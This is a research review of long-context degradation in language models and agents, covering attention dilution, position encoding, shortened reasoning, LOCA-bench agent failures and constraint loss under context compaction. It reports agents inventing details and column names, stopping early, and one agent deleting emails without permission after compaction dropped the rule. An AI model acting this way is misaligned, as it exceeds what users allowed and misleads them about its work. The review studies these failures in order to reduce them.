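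Neutral text did almost no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of five small open models in the study, stayed between 96 and 100 percent correct up to 32,000 tokens. When the added sentences had the same form as the evidence, it got only 11 to 21 percent right at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received from the eight heads that found it best in a short text. Depending on the model, this attention weight explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the weight dropped to about 0.35 and then got worse quickly, so a model can evidently work with much less than the 0.95 of the toy case.

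Most of the harm came from contradictions. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time if no other sentence gave the river a code, and 25 to 52 percent if at least one did. As Liu describes the task, nothing in the text shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. At 32,000 tokens, the average text contained about fifty wrong codes for the river, so the low scores on those texts are poor evidence of a failure of attention. The firmer finding is that large amounts of neutral text reduced most of these models' accuracy very little.

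Text that resembles the evidence may still do harm without contradicting it. Liu found that sentences sharing only the evidence's form hardly mattered, but tested this only up to 2,048 tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues found that distractors in the same format as the evidence lowered accuracy more than any other kind they tested. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, provide some causal evidence, which Liu's measurements can't. They identified attention heads that steer a model's overall attention, and increasing those heads' attention to the relevant text reduced the distraction.

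Liu's results also weaken the evidence from Du and colleagues' masking experiment, in which long inputs hurt models that could attend only to the relevant tokens. Liu reproduced the effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points once the input had 7,500 or more masked tokens. But in the task with the secret codes, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Masking leaves long gaps in the position numbering that don't occur in training, and these gaps may cause the drop. Whitespace gives better evidence that padding can hurt reasoning, though the effect depends heavily on the kind of padding. Adding 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by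 less than two points.

So a record with two rules for when stock goes down is dangerous for an orchestrator even if the record is short. Deleting the old rule or marking it as replaced would probably help more than cutting the same number of tokens elsewhere.

### Weak signals of position

Attention scores need position information to reflect word order reliably. Most open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. The pairs turn at different speeds. In a typical setup, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn, according to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026).

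Both the fast and the slow pairs can cause errors at long range. The fast pairs make the score fluctuate almost randomly with distance, so a query about a country may match "chair" better than "France" just because of the words' positions. The slow pairs barely change between neighbouring positions, so the model may be unable to tell which of two adjacent items came first. Reducing one problem makes the other worse. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which a given comparison can't avoid both problems.

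They then examined Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 49 test settings. Reasoning tasks were mainly vulnerable to reversed preferences, and tasks that required finding several items were mainly vulnerable to blurred positions. Adjusting the fast pairs without retraining improved accuracy in just under two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These figures reflect the best of several adjustments tried in each setting, so a user who had to choose one in advance would gain less.

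Position can't be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's attention on the evidence fell steeply as the text grew, even with RoPE (its position encoding) on, and fell faster with RoPE off.

### Few long examples in training

A model gets little training in connecting distant tokens. A training text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours, but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut SlimPajama, a widely used training collection, into texts of at most 2,048 tokens and counted the distances between tokens. Less than 5 percent of these distances were 1,536 tokens or more.

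To test whether a model handles a distance better when it occurs more often in training, An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens and the other on texts of up to about 4,000. They defined usable context as the length at which a model could still find two of four numbers planted in a text. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. Both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred roughly 100 billion times in their training. The researchers then changed the position numbers in finished models, replacing long distances that were rare in training with shorter, more common ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than 10 points on long-context tests without further training.

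This is good evidence for the models of 2024, most of which could use less than half the length that their developers had trained them on. But models need to learn more from long training examples than how to use distant text. A very long text may contain no question that requires all of it. Training a model to find a planted number 100,000 tokens back does little to teach it to check every part of a project against every other. A shortage of examples that require such checking would explain why multi-step tasks fail at shorter lengths than retrieval does. However, multi-step tasks may also fail sooner because they are harder, and An and colleagues tested only retrieval.

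### Less reasoning for a longer input

A question about the whole input takes more reasoning to answer as the input grows, but models tend to reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, given either alone or after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays. When the plays came first, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from about 24,200 tokens per problem to 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 64.0 percent. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by only 2.5 percentage points. In a closer analysis of two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

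The models did not seem confused. When their reasoning mentioned the plays, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. The models mostly cut checking. In one model, the reasoning up to the first proposed answer shrank by about 12 percent, and the reasoning after it by 36 percent. Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It finished within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46 percent when it also contained 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the extra context must have caused the difference. An orchestrator with a full context may therefore be less likely to check whether two parts fit together, even when it has found everything it needs.

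More reasoning seems to lengthen usable context. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long inputs can get before models fall below 80 percent accuracy on two long-context benchmarks. Its table lists several models twice, once with the label "8k", which apparently means a reasoning budget of about 8,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 13,500 tokens with the label and 2,600 without it. In the table's four such pairs, the labelled version reached four to eight times the length.

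But reasoning can't make up for evidence the model never finds. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, extra reasoning helped small Qwen3 models with short inputs but made little difference at around 10,000 tokens. Each reasoning token reads the context through the same attention, so it can pass on only the evidence that attention picks up.

### What training and architecture can change

Sparse attention can reduce dilution by letting each token attend to fewer others. If a model keeps only the thousand highest-scoring tokens out of a million, a lead of ten points in the toy case again gives a weight of 0.96, provided that the relevant token is among the thousand. But sparse attention does not help when an outdated decision closely resembles the current one, because both will score highly and be kept. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with sparse attention that was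 trained on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The report also includes tests of whether the model could find planted facts at 512,000 tokens, but it does not claim that length as supported.

A model with linear attention updates a fixed-size memory as it reads instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. This memory must lose some detail as the text gets longer, which is probably one reason developers rarely rely on linear attention alone. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that recent large models combine linear layers either with a few layers of ordinary softmax attention or with layers that attend only to the most recent tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the mixed design of Solar Open 2, a Korean model, raised its usable context from 128,000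 tokens to a million. The report gives no accuracy threshold for "usable", so the claim may mean only that the model accepts a million tokens.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has a window of a million tokens, uses linear attention in most layers and drops the position signal entirely. Its remaining full-attention layers have a gate, a learned control on how much of the attention output passes through. Models tend to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere on the first token. In earlier experiments with gates, that token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. But Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that those experiments stopped at 128,000 tokens, and that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention. It is therefore unclear whether the new design stops attention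 from collecting on the first token or whether the model does well for other reasons.

Training can also change where attention goes. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) report in *FocuSFT* that their fine-tuning method raised the share of attention on the context's content from 13.5 to 41.4 percent. Bansal and colleagues adjusted only the part of the model that computes queries, separately for each input. In the bug-finding test, this raised accuracy at 10,000 tokens from 10 to about 20 percent but slightly lowered it at 512. So some dilution depends on learned margins, which training can raise, though 20 percent is still a poor score. Shortened reasoning may be harder to fix, since Rodionov and colleagues found that prompts and targeted fine-tuning had only a limited effect on it.

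Newer models have stayed accurate on longer inputs. In Epoch AI's data, the longest input at which any model reached 80 percent accuracy rose from about 6,900 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 126,000 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Individual figures are unreliable, since four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025 scored about 123,000, 14,000, 26,000 and 877,000. Epoch AI's table ends in June 2025, but the shrinking losses on GraphWalks during 2026 suggest that the improvement continued. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from architecture, training on longer examples or more reasoning per question.

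## What happens when an agent's own record grows

In a fixed-input test, someone else writes the long text and the model reads it once, whereas an agent writes much of its own by acting. The agent chooses what to look at, so it can miss a fact by never opening the file that contains it. Its mistakes go into the record too. Its actions also change the things it has read about, so an observation that was correct at step 10 may be out of date by step 60.

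These records grow quickly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of programming problems. If that total counts the history again each time the harness resends it, the average prompt was about 52,000 tokens.

### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives an agent more information to work through without changing its instructions. It adapts 15 tasks from an earlier agent benchmark and runs them on local copies of services such as email, the course platform Canvas and the shop software WooCommerce. In one task, the agent must find all of a student's final exams in Canvas announcements and emails, and list them in a spreadsheet by starting time. A program fills the services with as many courses and messages as the tester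 wants, including distractions and exceptions such as courses without an exam.

A script measures the size of an environment by making the tool calls needed to read everything in it and counting the tokens returned. Zeng and colleagues used seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and generated five versions of each task at each size, for 75 runs per size and 525 in all. Another script passes or fails the agent by comparing the final state of the services and files with the correct one. The agents ran in a simple ReAct tool-calling loop, with no help in managing their context.

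The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Size | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2.1 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
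| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Every model did much worse in the largest environment than in the smallest. The paper reports an average of 68.1 percent for Opus 4.5, but the model's seven scores average 60.5 percent, so the scores at each size are safer to quote.

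Part of Opus 4.5's decline comes from its 200,000-token window, because the harness kept only the most recent tokens when a run outgrew it. The largest environment was too big to fit in the window. Runs also outgrew it at the 128K size, where they averaged 433,000 tokens, partly because Opus 4.5 had to repeat calls whose results the harness had cut. Gemini 3 Flash provides cleaner evidence of degradation because it had a window of more than a million tokens and still fell from 64.0 to 17.3 percent.

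The design doesn't isolate context rot in the strict sense, because a larger environment also contains more work. A student with more courses has more exams to list, and one wrong entry fails the whole task. If a model handled each record correctly 99 percent of the time, it would get through 10 records without a mistake 90 percent of the time, but 100 records only 37 percent of the time, with no loss of skill. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which varied steps and length separately, attributes the decline in its tasks to the number of steps.

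### How the long runs failed

Zeng and colleagues read through the agents' runs and describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in small environments:

- Agents combined evidence from several sources less well. In the exam task, a model ignored the exams announced by email and never opened the Canvas dashboard, which it needed to match exams to courses.
- They missed explicit instructions. One task told the agent to record results in an existing file without changing the column names. The agent never looked at the file and made up its own column names.
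- They stopped exploring too early. In a shop with more than 200 products, an agent fetched the first 100, found none that met the criteria and ended the task.
- They altered facts they had already found. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

The tool-call counts are consistent with early stopping. For most models, the number of calls and the length of runs rose with environment size up to about 96K, then levelled off even though there was more to read. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at the 128K size averaged only 101,000 tokens, which suggests that it often finished without reading everything. Models that read more tool output also tended to score higher. The early stopping resembles Rodionov and colleagues' finding that models check their reasoning less after a long input.

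Early stopping may be the most dangerous of the four for an orchestrator. A wrong column name makes a test fail, but if an orchestrator looks at half of the parts and concludes that none of them touches the stock count, there is no sign that it skipped the rest.

### What each remedy gained

Zeng and colleagues then tried six ways of managing the context at the 128K size. Three delete or shorten old material. The others tell the model how much room it has left, let it keep notes in files, or let it call tools by writing a program, so that only the program's final output enters the context. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

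| Strategy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Show remaining context | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Call tools through code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Each task is worth 1.3 points, so many of these differences amount to one or two tasks. Calling tools through code is the only strategy that clearly helped all three models, with gains of 8 tasks for GPT-5.2, 7 for Gemini and 10 for DeepSeek. It also shortened their runs. DeepSeek's fell from 191,000 tokens to 103,000.

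The small gains from deletion are weak evidence against it, because many of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini runs probably never triggered it. For those models, the harness began deleting only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, and their runs without any strategy averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, respectively.

Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0 to 40.0 percent when it called tools through the researchers' own code system, and to 49.3 percent with Anthropic's version. But it scored only 26.7 percent in Anthropic's general agent harness, which offers compaction and subagents. On the Canvas tasks, it started many subagents to collect quiz details without giving them the tools they needed. The failed attempts used up a lot of its context, and it had to start again, do the work itself, and made up some of the details.

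### Later models on the same tasks

Scores on LOCA-bench rose quickly during 2026. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran all 525 tasks with each model's full, unedited history in its context. Averaged over the seven environment sizes, Kimi K3 completed 69.7 percent of tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 62.9 percent. Their predecessors, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7, had averaged 31.2 and 35.2 percent in February. The settings differ somewhat because Luo and colleagues limited each run to 100 tool calls, but that limit can hardly explain higher scores. Performance still generally fell as the environment grew.

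GPT-5.2 had the best score at the largest size in February, 21.3 percent. By mid-2026, MiniMax M3, an open model with sparse attention and a million-token window, had reached 49.3 percent. MiniMax ran it in the benchmark's own code with the same simple loop, so the gain came from the model rather than a better harness.

In August, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with four harnesses at the two largest sizes.

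| Harness for Qwen3.8-Max | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes old history | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Removes old history and offers a search tool | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Calls tools through code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Also keeps the full history where code can search it | 89.3 | 86.7 |

With summaries, Qwen3.8-Max lost about a quarter of its score when the environment doubled in size. In February, GPT-5.2 had lost 45 percent over the same step. When Qwen3.8-Max called tools through code, it lost 3 tasks out of 75, which could be chance because Lin and colleagues ran each task once. The best combination of model and harness therefore now declines very little between these two sizes. But calling tools through code keeps most of the environment out of the context, so the result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3.8-Max would work with 256,000 tokens in its context.

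A good harness isn't enough for every model. Lin and colleagues tested five other models in their last harness. Between the two sizes, Qwen3.7-Max fell from 78.7 to 60.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 69.3 to 58.7, while Kimi K2.7 scored 30.7 and then 32.0. Kimi K2.7 seems to be limited by skill, since it failed about as often at both sizes. Weaker models made more errors in running their code or stopped too early on tasks that required adding up many records. Some of the tasks also stayed hard for newer models. Luo and colleagues sorted the 15 tasks into three groups. Kimi K3 completed 36.6 percent in the group where the agent mainly has to change something in a service, such as a shop's inventory, and more than 84 percent in each of the other two.

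The harness can matter about as much as a new model. In *Folio*, Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 75 LOCA-bench tasks as five sessions of 15, so that each session's history grew as the agent finished tasks. Every system used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their system solved 66 tasks, and the same software with model-written summaries solved 54. Claude Code solved 59 and Codex 57.

No result here goes beyond 256,000 tokens, although the benchmark's design allows larger environments. The tasks have also been public since February, so developers could have trained on similar ones.

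### Instructions that stop having an effect

LOCA-bench scores whether the final result is right. An orchestrator also has to keep to its instructions and avoid accidentally undoing its own decisions over hundreds of steps. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls it "behavioral state decay" when a requirement, an earlier attempt or a diagnosis stops influencing what the agent does next, though the information may still be in the context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples from database work, where an agent forgets an instruction such as "never modify production" or returns to an explanation it had already ruled out.

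BEAM is a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and one group of its questions tests whether a model still follows an instruction the user gave earlier. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max on the largest version, which has histories of 10 million tokens. The model scored 97.5 on the instruction questions when it could write programs that searched and filtered the stored history. It scored 76.3 when it could only call the same search functions as ordinary tools, with the results going straight into its context. The stored history was the same in both cases and contained the instruction. BEAM tests answers to questions, though, so an agent in the middle of a long job might do better or worse.

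*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a coding agent that steers a robot arm and must keep it away from an obstacle. The rule appears near the start of the conversation, tens of thousands of tokens before the arm gets close to the obstacle. Using a stronger model didn't remove the risk. The remedy was to store the obstacle's position outside the context and have a program check the planned route before the arm moves. A similar check could enforce the shop's rule that card numbers never enter its database, running whenever an agent changes the database.

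Contradictions are a harder case, because the agent needs both statements and their order. On BEAM's questions about contradictory statements, Lin and colleagues' harness scored 88.1, while three published memory systems scored between 32.5 and 58.8. Those systems extract facts from a conversation as it happens and often keep the latest version of a fact without its history. They also used different models from the harness, so the design doesn't explain the whole gap. If an orchestrator's notes record only that stock is reduced at payment, it can't tell whether a subagent that reduces stock when an item is added to the basket is following an old instruction or has made a mistake.

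### Early errors that the agent treats as fact

An error in an agent's record can do more harm than an error in a single answer, because later steps build on it. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, uses the term "context poisoning" for when a false statement gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it.

Breunig's example comes from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. In the original 1996 game, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. Several times the model concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

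The false belief fits the remake, so it may have come from the model's training data rather than from the long context. The long record made the error worse, since each failed search added more text about tea. This single anecdote about a 2025 model doesn't show how often such errors happen. The same thing could happen in a team of agents. If an orchestrator wrongly assumes that the stock code reserves items, it will write that into several subagents' instructions, and their reports will repeat the assumption as if they had confirmed it.

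Luo and colleagues tested whether checking a record for errors helps. In their system, PoS, the agent works from an explicit account of the current situation instead of its raw history. The account covers what the agent believes about each thing involved, what it still has to find out and what it still has to do. After every step, the agent updates the account, and a separate call to the same model checks it for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the evidence doesn't support. The agent corrects the account before it acts again. The table shows the percentage of LOCA-bench tasks completed, averaged over all sizes.

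| Model | Raw history | Account with checks | Account without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |

Without the checks, keeping an account was no better than leaving the whole history in the context. The agents evidently made enough errors in their accounts to cancel the benefit of a shorter record. The checks also use many tokens. On a different benchmark, where the agent diagnoses faults in software systems, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the raw history did.

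### Repeated actions and goal drift

Agents with long records also repeat themselves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes 2025 work on web agents that completed 40 to 50 percent of short tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history, the rate fell below 10 percent, even though the information the agents needed was still in the context. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another 2025 study, coding agents in long conversations reread files, repeated failed tool calls, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the context further.

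Luo and colleagues measured this in newer models. PoS looks at the agent's last eight steps and calculates a health score:

health = 1 − persistence × (the larger of stagnation and recurrence).

Persistence is the share of open requirements that stayed open throughout the eight steps. Stagnation is the share of steps that made no progress, and recurrence measures how often the agent returned to an earlier situation. Suppose an agent started with four open requirements, three are still open, and no step made progress. Its health is 1 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, and PoS treats a score of 0.25 or less as a sign that the agent is stuck. Because persistence multiplies the rest, an agent that makes steady progress on a long requirement keeps a high score even while that requirement stays open.

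By this measure, even strong models often got stuck. On 103 fault-diagnosis cases, PoS flagged Kimi K3 in 74 percent of runs and GLM-5.3 in 53 percent. Kimi K3 still solved slightly more of the cases, so a run can get stuck for a while and still succeed. The most common pattern on LOCA-bench was drift, in which the agent keeps making changes or gathering information that doesn't help with its current requirement. When PoS detects a pattern, it prompts the agent with what to avoid and what kind of progress to look for. Removing this step lowered LOCA-bench scores by 4.8 to 8.2 points. On LOCA-bench, however, the model itself judges whether a step made progress, so PoS will miss drift that the model mistakes for progress.

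In one run, Kimi K3 was investigating slow requests to an inventory service and had not determined whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing. It kept searching logs that couldn't settle the question. At step 22, PoS corrected it with a prompt to stop repeating that search and look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The next three steps made little progress. The agent then checked processor activity, which pointed to the service itself, and submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27.

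Agents can also keep making progress for a long time. MiniMax had M3 speed up numerical code on a graphics processor. It worked for about 24 hours, made 1,959 tool calls and submitted 147 versions, the best of which was the 145th. Most of the other models MiniMax tried, except Claude Opus 4.7, stopped improving within their first 30 submissions and quit. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced a published machine-learning result over ten days and turned to its human supervisor about two dozen times. Both agents had a source of correction outside their own record. M3 got a measured speed after every submission, so it could not mistake a worse version for a better one. An orchestrator dividing up a project gets no such score until the parts are combined.

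### Requirements that arrive over many turns

Most tests state the whole task at the start, but real users add requirements, change their minds and correct the work partway through. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, models are fairly good at choosing the right tool when the request comes in a single turn, but substantially worse when they have to keep track of a situation over several turns.

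LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, gives an idea of how accuracy changes as the history gets longer. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Max the same kinds of questions with about 50 past sessions (115,000 tokens) and with about 500 (1.5 million tokens), and the model searched the stored history by writing code. Its accuracy on facts the user had stated in one session was 98.6 percent with the short history and 100 percent with the long one. With the long history, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 87.2 percent on facts the user had later updated, from 88.0 to 81.2 percent on questions that drew on several sessions, and from 100 to 83.3 percent on the user's preferences. The model's programs reliably found a single relevant session but often missed part of the evidence when it was spread over several.

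This means the shop's orchestrator is fairly likely to remember a requirement that the customer states once and never changes. It is less likely to get the stock rule right if the customer settles it in the first week, changes it when refunds come up and adds an exception for pre-orders a month later. LongMemEval only tests whether a model can give the current rule when asked. An orchestrator also has to notice, without being asked, that the exception affects work it has already accepted.

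This weakness may shrink with training. MiniMax argues that developers have mostly trained and tested coding agents on single requests. For M3, it built a simulated user who adds requirements, gives corrections and switches tasks mid-session.

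## Summaries, notes and search as replacements for a full view

An agent that has nearly filled its context window can continue only if its harness deletes old material, replaces it with a summary, or moves it somewhere the agent can look it up. In each case, an orchestrator stops seeing part of the project's history and has to divide the work and combine the parts using what remains.

### Clearing old tool output

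The simplest method, observation masking, removes only the results of old tool calls. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested a version that replaces results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions. In their early tests with the coding agent SWE-agent, tool results made up about 84 percent of an average turn. Masking therefore removes most of the text but keeps a record of what the agent did and why. The agent loses the evidence behind that record, which usually becomes apparent when it has to open the same file again.

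The comparison covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Qwen3-Coder 480B performed about equally well with its full history (53.4 percent solved), with masking (54.8 percent) and with a model summarizing old turns (53.8 percent). Masking and summaries each cut the cost per problem by about half, from $1.29 to $0.61 and $0.64 respectively. One of the five set-ups, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, did worse, falling from 40.4 percent to 36.4 with masking and 31.4 with summaries. Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because the reasoning and actions still accumulate.

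Old copies of files take up context and can also be wrong. After an agent edits a file, the earlier version is still in its history, and the agent may try to replace a line that is no longer there. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, found that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats. Their harness keeps a list of the files the agent has opened and inserts the current contents of each before every step. Across four models and 573 tasks, this cut input tokens by 9 to 50 percent with comparable pass rates. An orchestrator can reload the project's code this way because the code is always on disk, but it can't reload the reason for a decision that nobody wrote down.

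Shortening a file is riskier than removing it. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) describes a model that received compressed code and rewrote a line that does not exist in the real file. The paper recommends choosing files well and showing them whole, then cutting whole lines if the text must be shortened.

### Compaction

Most coding agents eventually fall back on compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex. When the token count passes a threshold below the window size, Codex sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Gemini CLI does much the same, while Claude Code first tries steps that use less compute, such as compressing large tool results.

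Agents often keep the full history in storage, but they do not reread it for each new summary. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to write a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. So each compaction starts from the previous summary plus what has happened since. Codex shows users a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

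A summary usually keeps the goal, the current work and the next steps, and drops detail. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that, in four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, summary length hardly changes with the length of the history or the wording of the request. A longer history therefore loses more detail. Recent discoveries are compressed as heavily as old ones, and the agent has to spend tokens rediscovering what was lost.

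The most careful comparison so far found that this matters surprisingly little for test scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of compaction in one harness on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from their compiled files, and training small models. One method was a plain summary written by the agent's own model. The others cleared old tool results as well as summarizing, saved the full history to a file, deleted old reasoning before summarizing, or had a smaller model write the summary. None of them beat the plain summary. Deleting old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way, so a method that is safe for one model may harm another.

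Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's performance did not decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. These results come from only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each task per setting.

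Salle and colleagues attribute the good results to the tasks. The goal never changes and the agent's work is saved on disk, so after a compaction the agent can re-read its files and recover nearly everything. But it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

### Ten summaries in a row

The first message of each program-rebuilding task contains three such rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for the summary explicitly call for constraints that should persist. Even so, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

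Losses build up because each summary is made from the last one. Suppose that every compaction keeps a given constraint with probability 0.95, and that nothing restores a constraint once it has gone. The chance that it survives n compactions is

0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for n = 10 and 0.21 for n = 30.

If each compaction keeps 95 percent of a project's constraints, about 60 percent survive ten compactions and fewer than half survive fourteen. For 95 percent to survive ten compactions, each compaction would have to keep 99.5 percent. If a project has 20 constraints and the losses are independent, a single compaction at the 95 percent rate keeps all of them only 36 percent of the time.

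The measured losses do not follow this curve exactly. About 69 percent of the rules survived the first compaction, 36 percent the tenth and 12 percent the thirtieth. If every compaction had lost as large a share as the first, only 3 percent would have survived ten. After the first compaction, the loss averaged 5 to 7 percent per compaction, close to the assumed rate. The match is rough, because the runs with many compactions came mostly from the GPT models, which lost more. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Opus 4.6's 0.51.

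Salle and colleagues could not show that the missing rules led agents to cheat, since the cheating they saw began before the first compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of harm in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for permission before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the rule was missing from the summary.

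Wang and colleagues planted constraints in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17 percent survived a single compaction. Salle and colleagues found a survival rate of 81 percent for 269 constraints in 44 real coding sessions. The rate in Wang's study was lower because mostly small open models wrote the summaries, and the constraint typically appeared once, at the start of a long text on other matters.

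In the real coding sessions, summaries dropped some kinds of constraint far more often than others: 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8 percent of the limits on what to leave alone. In the online shop, a summary would probably keep the requirement to build a refunds page, but it would be much more likely to drop the customer's instruction not to touch the payment code.

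### Files the agent reads again

Wang and colleagues largely stopped the loss by storing constraints outside the summary. A separate small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the harness attaches to every compacted context. More than 90 percent of the constraints made it into the list. The summarizing model never rewrites the list, so a constraint with a 90 percent chance of being copied into it still has a 90 percent chance of being there after ten compactions. If a summary kept 90 percent of constraints at each compaction, only 35 percent would survive ten.

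Re-reading a fixed file works for the same reason. Every reading starts from the original, so an agent that overlooks a rule on one reading can still find it on the next. The agent has to read the file, which is a good reason for the harness to insert it automatically. The file also has to stay fixed, because an agent that regularly shortens its notes from memory is summarizing its own summaries again, which causes the same decay.

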